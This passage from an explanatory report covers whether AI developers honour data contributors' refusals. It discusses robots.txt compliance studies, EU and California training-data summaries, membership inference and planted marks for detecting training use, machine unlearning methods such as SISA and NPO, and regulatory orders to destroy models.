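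Assistants complied much less often when they relied on outside software. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Meta's assistant and thousands of apps in ChatGPT's store to fetch pages from the two sites. The built-in crawlers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant followed the file. The apps used 23 crawlers run by other companies, and only one of these read the file and followed it. Twenty never requested it.

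In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) describe a larger experiment at Duke University. They logged visits from 130 self-declared bots to 36 university websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they also replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version allowed nearly everything, the second specified a 30-second wait between pages, the third opened only one part of the site, and the last closed the whole site to all but eight mostly search-related bots.

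For the last two versions, each bot's score was the share of its requests that went to places it was allowed to visit. The full ban allowed only robots.txt itself, so a bot that requested nothing else would score 1, while a bot that requested the file once and then nine pages would score 0.1.

| Bot | Only one part open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
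| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, assistant) | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot (Amazon, AI search) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot (Apple, AI search) | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Headless browsers (various) | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Average compliance across bot categories fell from 0.62 for the waiting time to 0.31 for the partial ban and 0.26 for the full ban. Part of that fall comes from how compliance was measured, since many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before being asked to. OpenAI's two crawlers were an exception, obeying the full ban much better than the partial one.

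Applebot probably scored low because it was following Googlebot's rules, rather than ignoring the university's file. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot does this when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the university's file named Googlebot and allowed it. This would also explain why Applebot obeyed the files on both of Liu and colleagues' sites, since one barred it by name and the other barred all crawlers. A site owner who didn't know about Apple's rule could easily write a file that failed to keep Applebot out.

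Some bots also check the rules too rarely to notice a change. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers in the Duke study reread robots.txt within a week. Kim and colleagues also found visits from bots that may have been falsely using the names of 18 well-known bots, though usually only a handful of visits for each name.

Both studies are most informative about companies that identify their crawlers, because a scraper that poses as an ordinary visitor rarely appears in the results under its own name. Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are popular with scrapers, almost completely ignored the full ban. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared ones. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

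There is fairly good evidence that large developers' training crawlers obey a complete ban, with ByteDance's the main exception. The evidence is much weaker for software that fetches pages on a user's behalf. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* draws the same distinction in its review of earlier work, noting that AI agents browsing the web often don't follow robots.txt. Some companies don't think such software should have to. Since late 2025, OpenAI's documentation has warned that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. That is reasonable when somebody wants one page summarised, but it leaves publishers with less control over AI answers than over training.

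### Refusals that never reach the training data

A developer whose crawler obeys every robots.txt file can still train on the work of people who refused permission. The simplest reason is that the work may have been collected before they refused. The training dataset C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot the same day would have stopped the crawler's later visits, but its old articles would still be in every copy of C4.

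Developers can account for permissions that changed after a crawl by rechecking old data before training. The team behind Apertus, a multilingual model, applied newer robots.txt files to pages from earlier crawls. The company Spawning designed ai.txt for a similar purpose. Developers are supposed to read it when they download pictures or other media for training, so owners can change their permissions even after a dataset has listed their work. Neither method affects models that have already been trained.

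Copies are harder to control because a photographer may block every AI crawler on her own site, but a fan can still post her picture on a site that blocks none. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied this problem in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Like LAION's dataset, CommonPool contains links rather than pictures, and its links lead to the image files, not the pages where the images appeared. A picture on Pinterest, for example, sits on a server at pinimg.com, and a downloader who checks for a robots.txt file will find that server's. The picture is no longer connected to anything the photographer wrote on her own page.

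The owners of the sites that host the images often object too. Lee and colleagues read the terms of the 50 domains that supplied the most English-captioned samples, about 45% of the total. Sites whose terms prohibit scraping supplied about 60% of the samples from these domains.

Some refusals stay with an image when it is copied into a dataset. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English samples in CommonPool carry a copyright notice in the caption, in the image or in its metadata. A developer would have to check all three, because few samples had a notice in more than one place. About 11% of the 955 images they inspected by hand had watermarks, which software did not reliably detect. On a measure that combines missed watermarks and false alarms, one detector scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test but only 47 on these images.

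Many authors have no control over a robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had not heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it. But more than three quarters of the 1,182 artists' websites the researchers examined were with eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file, and none of the artists using that version had done so.

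Even on Squarespace, where artists could refuse AI crawlers by pressing a button, only 17% of 293 artists had done so. Squarespace promised that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", which a robots.txt file cannot guarantee, and did not list the crawlers the setting covered. Carbonmade, a smaller host, blocked GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler for all its customers by default. This protected artists who had never heard of either crawler, but it also made the choice for any who would have been happy to contribute.

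## Can contributors find out whether a model was trained on their data?

A photographer can block every AI crawler and still not know whether a developer trained on her pictures. Unless she can show that it did, she can't sue over an ignored opt-out, claim a licence fee or ask for her work's removal. The publisher Like Company had this problem in its case against Google. Szpunar accepted that Gemini had presumably used the publisher's articles to answer questions, but found no evidence that Google had trained on them.

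How much a contributor can find out depends mainly on how far the developer cooperates.

### Provenance records

A developer with a complete provenance record could look up the photographer's work. Such records are rare because details of licences and consent often get lost when data is copied, as Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*.

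Jia and colleagues want every dataset and model to carry a record of all its sources, however small. Nobody has yet found a compact way to store this for millions of contributors. The record would also have to cover filtering, because the model never saw documents that a quality filter removed. With existing tools, people have to enter this information by hand, so Jia and colleagues propose that training software log it automatically.

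Paid deals are not much easier to trace. Of the 73 publicly known data deals that Jia and colleagues examined, 57 disclosed no price and only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data. If a forum sells its archive, a member may read about the sale in the news but not learn whether the buyer used her posts.

### The EU's training-data summary

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model they offer in the EU. For older models, developers have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

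| Source | What the developer must give | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for those above 3% of all the public data of that type (text, images and so on) | Names of smaller ones |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Who licensed it |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Other names, if it describes the content |
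| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains (more for small companies) |
| Users' data | Whether it trained on any, and from which products | Which users |

The summary covers every stage of training but not the material a model retrieves while answering. It gives the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". It doesn't list individual works, because the Commission thought that would go beyond a summary. The site of an association that publishes a few dozen oral histories in Mada would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary. Even a full list of domains wouldn't help the photographer if the developer had found her picture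 on a fan's site.

Developers were slow to publish even this much. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Microsoft had posted a similar document for its Phi-4 model. Its answer to the template's question about public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

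The Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026, and many more summaries appeared around then. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which dated version. If they had, a contributor could search that version for her own pages.

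According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries by early December and listed 46 models that seemed to lack one. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades don't measure legal compliance, because the lab treats the template's optional fields as mandatory. The missing list of domains is more serious because the template explicitly asks for it. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the data.

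California has had a similar law since January 2026, with similar results. OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms without identifying specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI is challenging the law, and its appeal was undecided in late November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

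Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that longer lists might not be enough, because they would still hide the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. But a longer list would be a big improvement for a contributor who only wants to know whether her work is in the dataset.

### Searching open training data

A few developers publish their training data, so anybody can search it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does this for its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace, released in 2025, takes a model's answer and finds long runs of words that also appear in the training data, with links to the documents. A match proves that the document was in the data, but the model may have got the words elsewhere, since the same sentence may appear in hundreds of other places. The tool also misses paraphrases, so an answer that draws heavily on one article may show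 no match.

For most commercial models, contributors have no published training data to search. A developer could instead prove to an auditor what it trained on, without showing the data to the public. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed such a "proof of training data" in 2023. The developer gives the auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor reruns parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one saved copy to the next. The national data trust imagined by Chan and colleagues would rely on similar checks.

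Rerunning the training works better for showing that the declared data produced the model than for ruling out a small undeclared addition. Reruns on different hardware rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. A few undeclared documents, or one photographer's work, might change the model no more than that.

### Membership inference

Without the developer's help, a contributor has to test the model from outside. Membership inference asks whether a model finds a text more predictable than it would have without training on it. The usual measure is the loss, or average surprise per token:

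loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss means that the text was easy to predict, which may just be because it is formulaic. For example, any competent model will have a low loss on a standard insurance disclaimer. Better tests therefore compare the model's loss with that of a reference model that didn't train on the text.

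*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and tested it on classifiers, including some trained on hospital discharge records. Large language models are harder to test because they learn from trillions of tokens and may read a given document only once, so it leaves a faint trace. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to models of up to a billion parameters. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, the test scored the training document higher less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

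*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how faint a trace training data leaves in a model. The team repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, one of Ai2's small models, and inserted one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. It then compared the result with Ai2's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions. Nobody has such a closely matched reference model outside an experiment.

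Training a model once on a new document made the document's tokens about 2% more likely on average, relative to those of its partner. But the effect varied so much between documents that a test set to flag 1% of documents the model hadn't been trained on flagged only 3.8% of those it had. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the test flagged would be false alarms. Without a reference model, the best test did only slightly better than chance.

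The test worked better on short, formulaic text. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, it caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Repetition helped even more. The test caught 6% of scientific papers that the model had been trained on once, 14% of those it had been trained on twice, 41% at four times and 79% at eight. So membership inference is more likely to work for a news report that dozens of sites have copied than for something that exists in one place.

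### Comparing old texts with new ones

A contributor also has to show how often the test would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this is impossible for a commercial model, because outsiders would have to retrain it without the text and have neither the rest of the data nor the money.

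Comparing a model's loss on suspected training texts with its loss on texts published after training ended can mislead, because the two sets also differ in date. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer trained on its 2022 articles, and finds that the model's loss is much lower on them than on articles published after training ended. The newer articles mention elections, films and ministers that weren't in the training data, so they would be harder to predict even if the developer had excluded the newspaper entirely. Banaei and colleagues note that on several published benchmarks of this kind, simple classifiers that didn't use the model distinguished old texts from new ones better than the membership tests did.

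The newspaper could remove most of the difference in subject matter by comparing articles from the month before the cutoff with articles from the month after, but this wouldn't show whether the model was trained on older articles. The developer may also have last crawled the site a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested articles were in the training data.

### Testing a whole collection

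Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. The OLMo experiment paired documents from a collection with texts of the same kind that the model definitely hadn't read. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An association with a few dozen recordings to transcribe could supply that many documents, but finding suitable unread texts and a good reference model is difficult. When Banaei and colleagues used an earlier public version of OLMo as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs.

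Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to distrust tests that compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it more easily even without having trained on it. Publication also affects what appears elsewhere on the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia contains a lot about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that it trained on the book.

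Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect after inserting documents, mostly scientific papers, into a model's training data. The insertions made the tokens of other scientific papers, which the model hadn't been trained on, about 4% more likely. That is more than the roughly 2% that a paper gained from being trained on itself. Without well-matched documents for comparison, a publisher could mistake a model's training on its competitors' work for training on its own, and testing more documents wouldn't correct the error.

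### Planting a mark

Contributors can avoid most of these problems by preparing before they publish. For example, the photographer could generate 1,000 random strings of the same length, such as "vR8xJ4tG-603d", and leave the list with a notary. She would then draw one at random, record which one she drew, and put it on her pages, perhaps hidden in the code where only crawlers read it. When a new model comes out, she would measure its loss on all 1,000 strings and rank the strings by loss.

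Suppose the model has never trained on her string. Some string must still come first, but the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that the first one is hers is 1 in 1,000. In general,

chance of a place in the top k without training ≤ k / 1,000

so a place in the top ten would carry a false-alarm risk of at most 1%. She doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or to build a reference model. Zhang and colleagues recommend the test for this reason. It depends on a fair draw and on a string so meaningless that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

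The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the chance that a photographer's string comes first by luck when the model never saw it, not the chance that the developer is innocent. If 10,000 photographers tested a model that had trained on the work of ten of them, about ten of the others would also come first by luck, so only half of the accusations would be right even if the test caught all ten real cases. Testing many models creates a similar risk, since a photographer who tries 50 models that never saw her string has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A longer list of strings solves both problems with little extra work.

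A test for a planted mark is much more likely to miss it than to raise a false alarm. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, planted strings in the training data of small models. Detection improved with longer strings and as more documents carried the string, up to about 200 documents. Larger training sets made the marks harder to detect unless the model was larger too. They also tested BLOOM (176 billion parameters), using random-looking strings of characters that already occurred in its training data, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper can easily put a string on 90 pages, but someone with a single essay online can't.

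Developers may also remove the mark without meaning to. Software that deletes duplicate passages looks for this sort of repetition, and software that extracts the readable text from a page may drop anything hidden. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. Readers can't see the difference, but a developer who standardises characters would restore the original letters. Contributors who use this method also weaken one another's marks.

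Detection also depends on when a document was marked and when the model was trained on it. In the OLMo experiment, documents near the start of the 50 billion tokens kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Post-training then left 89% of the average effect. A mark also can't be used to detect training on copies that crawlers took before it was added.

The test also needs the model's probabilities. Anyone can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services return only text. The photographer could still type in the first half of her string, and if the model completed it, that would be very strong evidence. But the model can do this only if it has memorised the string, and training can make a string slightly more probable long before the model can reproduce it.

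### Detecting a use but not its purpose

Marks can help enforce a developer restriction. Suppose the hospital from the first section gives its notes to two companies for diagnosis research and plants a different string in each copy. If one of the strings later ranks first among 1,000 in a third company's model, the hospital knows the notes leaked and whose copy they came from.

The same test is almost useless for the hospital's original condition, that nobody use the notes to price insurance. Both companies were allowed to train on the notes, so finding the string in their models doesn't show that either broke the condition. If one company then sells its model to an insurer, the test result stays the same. The EU summary doesn't help either, because companies have to state the purpose of each crawler in it but not what customers do with the finished model. To find out, the hospital would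 need an audit clause or a court order that lets it see the company's sales contracts or the insurer's pricing system.

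## Can a trained model be made to forget restricted data?

Suppose a planted string shows that a developer trained a model on a photographer's pictures, and the developer agrees to remove them. Deleting the files won't change the model's weights, so the developer would also have to undo what the model learned from them, which researchers call "machine unlearning". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in unlearning to around 2016, when people began looking for a way to apply the GDPR's right to erasure to trained models. Lawyers still dispute whether the right covers trained models.

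### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Exact unlearning means any procedure that gives the same result as this retraining. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model reads documents, so two runs on identical data produce different weights, and "the same result" has to mean the same probabilities. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning this way: training on a document and then unlearning it must produce each possible model with the same probability as never training on it.

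Approximate unlearning allows a stated tolerance, ε. One common version requires that, for any set M of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in M) / P(retrained model is in M) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, unlearning can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely than retraining would. Researchers have proved such guarantees for simple models, in one case by correcting the weights in a single calculated step and hiding the remaining error with random noise. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods were designed for models such as classifiers and don't carry over easily to generative AI. Most "unlearning" for language models has no such guarantee, only evidence that the altered model does about as well as a retrained one on certain tests.

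### Sharded training and its cost

Bourtoule and colleagues made exact unlearning cheaper by planning for it before training. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), works as follows.

1. The developer splits the training data at random into separate parts called shards, say 20, and puts each document in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
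3. It feeds each model its shard in slices and saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, all 20 models vote.
5. When a contributor withdraws a document, the developer deletes it, goes back to the copy saved before that document's slice, and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining one shard, or 5% of the work, even without the saved copies. Several deletions at once will probably fall in different shards. If K documents are spread at random over S shards,

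expected share of shards to retrain = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletions per shard. If the developer instead handled requests one by one, 20 deletions would take as much computation as one full training run, compared with 20 full runs without shards.

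Duplicates increase the amount of retraining. If a dozen websites carried the same news article and the developer hadn't removed the extra copies, withdrawing the article would mean retraining about nine of the 20 models.

With 50 slices, the saved copies reduce retraining by about a third on average. Removing a document from the last slice requires redoing only about 4% of its shard's training, but removing one from the first slice requires redoing all of it.

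In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. It handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced that drop to about two points, but the guarantee doesn't cover those pictures.

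Language models need far more data than these classifiers, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the web would probably all be noticeably worse than one trained on all of it, and the developer would have to run all 20 for every answer. SISA also can't be added after training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can make an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B compatible with this kind of removal, because the developer would have had to train it differently from the start.

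### Who loses accuracy?

Sharding does the most harm to the groups that appear least in the data. Suppose a hospital has 200,000 notes in standard English and 200 in a local dialect. With 20 shards, each model gets 10,000 standard notes but only ten in the dialect. Voting won't help much, because all 20 models are weak on the dialect. Bourtoule and colleagues also expect larger losses in accuracy when each model sees few examples of each class (each possible answer).

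Korbinian Koch and Marcus Soll measured this effect in 2023 and found that most of the accuracy loss from SISA was in rare classes. Standard corrections for unbalanced data didn't eliminate the difference. Even when a common class outnumbered a rare one by only ten to one, a single small model trained on a balanced sample, with the rest of the data discarded, performed better than SISA and was just as quick to retrain. Koch and Soll studied categories of answers rather than groups of people, but a model could lose accuracy on a rare disease or a small dialect for the same reason.

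Bourtoule and colleagues tested grouping training data by how likely its owners were to withdraw it, using the example of a company that operates in countries with different attitudes to privacy. On simple tasks, this saved retraining time with little or no loss of average accuracy. But if one community's patients were especially likely to withdraw, the grouping that required the least retraining would confine their notes to a few shards, the subsets of data used to train separate models, and most of the models would never learn from those notes.

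Some evidence does favor SISA. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) found that SISA gave fairer results than ordinary retraining when deletions fell unevenly across groups.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these effects, whatever the method. In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023), deleting a random 20% of the data and retraining barely changed accuracy on any of three datasets. On COMPAS, a set of American criminal records, accuracy was 65.2% with all the data and 65.4% after the deletions. That average would hardly change even if the model became much worse for a group that made up 2% of the people. The paper's own unlearning method, which is also designed to limit disparities between groups, scored 64.2% on the same test, so the fairness constraint reduced accuracy by about one point.

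### Unlearning in language models

Retraining a large language model every time data is withdrawn is impractical, so most methods adjust the trained model's weights instead. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, mentions a 2023 competition that counted a method as efficient only if it used less than 20% of the resources needed for retraining. These methods need a "forget set", the data to remove, and usually a "retain set", a sample of what the model should keep.

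Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training in reverse:

new weights = current weights + η × g

Here g is the direction in which the error on the forget set grows fastest, and η is again a small step size. This doesn't truly subtract the data's contribution, because the software calculates g from the finished weights. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. A model that had never seen a news article would still predict most of the article's sentences fairly well, but gradient ascent can continue until the trained model produces gibberish. Extra training on the retain set reduces the damage.

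Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model to avoid them, making smaller updates as the model moves away from them. A variant called SimNPO does this without comparing the model to its original version, while AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. RMU instead scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes the forget set. Prompt-based methods add material to the model's input without changing its weights.

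Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, shaped how researchers test unlearning. TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, apply an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 authors, and compare the result with a model trained without those authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference can still detect that the text was in the training data. Most of the eight methods in the original MUSE tests stopped the recitation, but they often harmed the model's general ability and worked poorly when unlearning requests were repeated.

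TOFU's main measure, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from the retrained model's. A high score means the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The test uses only 40 questions when a model forgets two authors, compared with 400 for 20 authors, so it can more easily miss a difference in the smaller case.

The best methods have improved since then. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared six methods on a Llama model with three billion parameters. Under ordinary questioning, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had consistently high forget quality and kept the model's general ability fairly stable. RMU preserved general ability about as well, but its forgetting became less reliable as the forget set grew. The two prompt-based methods got much worse with larger forget sets.

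Researchers have also become more careful about side effects. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) checks for lost general knowledge, repetitive output and less useful answers. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports whichever version of a model forgot the most while keeping at least 95% of its original usefulness. This compares methods fairly, but it requires a good test of what the model has forgotten, and few contributors' data comes with one. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) still includes a retrained model as a reference. Researchers can afford to retrain a small model, but a developer who could afford to retrain a commercial one wouldn't need an approximate method.

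These tests mostly examine a model's outputs, and people can often recover knowledge that the model seems to have lost. Removal that is harder to reverse takes more computing power. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a partly randomised copy of a model to imitate the unlearned version. In small experiments, the knowledge was about as hard to recover from the copy as from a retrained model, but making the copy took 60–80% of the computing power that retraining would have needed.

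### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, and achieving one doesn't achieve the other. Removal takes the influence of particular data out of the model's weights, while suppression stops the model, or the software around it, from producing certain outputs.

A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating a patient's notes, but the model keeps everything it learned from them. If a law requires the developer to remove the notes from the training data, the filter probably isn't enough. Conversely, a model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because he appears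 in people's personal photographs.

To prevent this, the developer would have to remove more than the disputed pictures, but it's hard to say how much more. Removing Spider-Man might also mean removing comic books and photographs of children in Halloween costumes. A filter would have to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so someone would have to train part of the system on the material they wanted to get rid of.

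Neither approach necessarily protects a patient who withdraws her notes. Even if the hospital retrains its model without them, someone could type in her age and address, and the model might infer her illness from patterns in similar patients' data. People can also use a seemingly harmless answer in harmful ways that no change to the model would prevent. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can support some legal aims but won't ensure full compliance, so judges and policymakers should decide what counts as a reasonable best effort.

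Some contributors don't need to control what a model can produce. An illustrator may object to a company profiting from her work but not mind that its model can still draw Spider-Man. Exact unlearning gives her what she wants, a model that the company could have produced without her work. The Mickey Mouse example is a good reason not to rely on removal to control outputs, but it doesn't count against removal for people who only want to withdraw their work.

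Li, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, also sees more promise in unlearning as a court remedy, and blames its slow progress on legal vagueness rather than technical limits. Li's example is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers asked for an order to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. A federal judge refused in March 2025, partly because the request's scope was too unclear. The two sides had already settled suppression for the time being by agreeing that Anthropic would keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, but they still disagreed about training. A precise list of songs would have answered the judge's concern about scope. But if a court ordered those songs removed from an existing model, the developer would still have to choose between expensive retraining and a cheaper method that isn't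 guaranteed to work.

### Why unlearning can't enforce "research only"

Even perfect removal would enforce only some of a contributor's conditions, because it removes the data for every purpose. If the hospital from the first section withdraws its notes, exact unlearning fulfills the request. But if the hospital allows diagnosis research and forbids insurance pricing, removing the notes ends the permitted use along with the forbidden one. Suppressing the model's ability to estimate health risks wouldn't help either, because the doctor needs the same estimates as the insurer.

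A developer could keep the full model for researchers and give everyone else a version without the notes. This would respect the condition if the developer controlled who used which version. But ten contributors with ten different conditions could require up to 1,024 versions, one for each combination of their data. Removable modules are meant to avoid training each version separately.

Unlearning is much better suited to restrictions on which developers may use the data. If the notes reach a company that never had permission to use them, the hospital will want them removed for every purpose. Unlearning also suits cases where an agreement breaks down, as in Norway's Mímir project, where the team removed the disputed newspapers and retrained.

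In either case, the contributor largely has to trust the developer. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest developer, who uses the training procedure itself as evidence that the data was removed. An outside test can't confirm that a document was removed if the same test couldn't detect it in the original model.

### Orders to destroy models

A regulator can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had deceptively collected data about Facebook users. Although the company had already closed, the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from it, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

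The next order, in 2021, was against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The order required it to delete those photos and the models it had developed from users' pictures. Similar orders followed against the doorbell company Ring, Weight Watchers and others, according to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in the law journal Jotwell.

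Destruction spares the regulator from tracing the data's influence or putting a price on a loss of privacy. Kaminski suggests that the FTC also had an institutional reason to favour it, because in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to recover money.

The main objection to destroying a model is that the penalty can be grossly disproportionate to the offence. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that this would often be the case, for example in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. In a later article that Kaminski reviews, Wilf-Townsend describes the FTC's approach as a "no bad bytes" rule. Such a rule could require destroying an entire general model because of a hospital's notes, even if they supplied only one in 220,000 of its training tokens. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how blameworthy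 the developer was, who would suffer, and whether unlearning or filtering would be enough. Kaminski replies that working out the data's share of the value would bring back the valuation problems that destruction avoids.

Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski also reviews, separates orders that punish unlawful data collection from orders that respond to a harmful use. She describes the second kind as more like product recalls. The FTC moved towards recalls in its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain it accused of using face recognition unfairly on shoppers. Recalls come closer to enforcing a purpose restriction because they depend on how a model was used. But Lee warns that destroying a general model could hurt many businesses that had built on it for other purposes, while the company responsible for the harm might lose very little.

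South Korea has come closest to destroying a model because of a purpose restriction. Kakao Pay, a payment service, passed data on about 40 million users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay used it to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to lack the money for purchases in Apple's App Store. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, according to the regulator's statement (PIPC, 2025). In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions against it, holding that users had agreed to the use of their data for identification and billing but not for the scores (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The order to destroy the model suited this case because users had never agreed to the model's only purpose.

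European privacy regulators have mostly acted against the underlying data rather than the models trained on it, according to a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They may be able to go further, since the European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that national regulators can order a company to erase a model. Copyright cases could put similar pressure on developers. The Munich ruling against Suno also prohibits the copies of the six songs that Suno's model has memorised, Conventus Law reports. If the ruling survives, Suno will probably have to remove the songs from the model or stop offering it in Germany.

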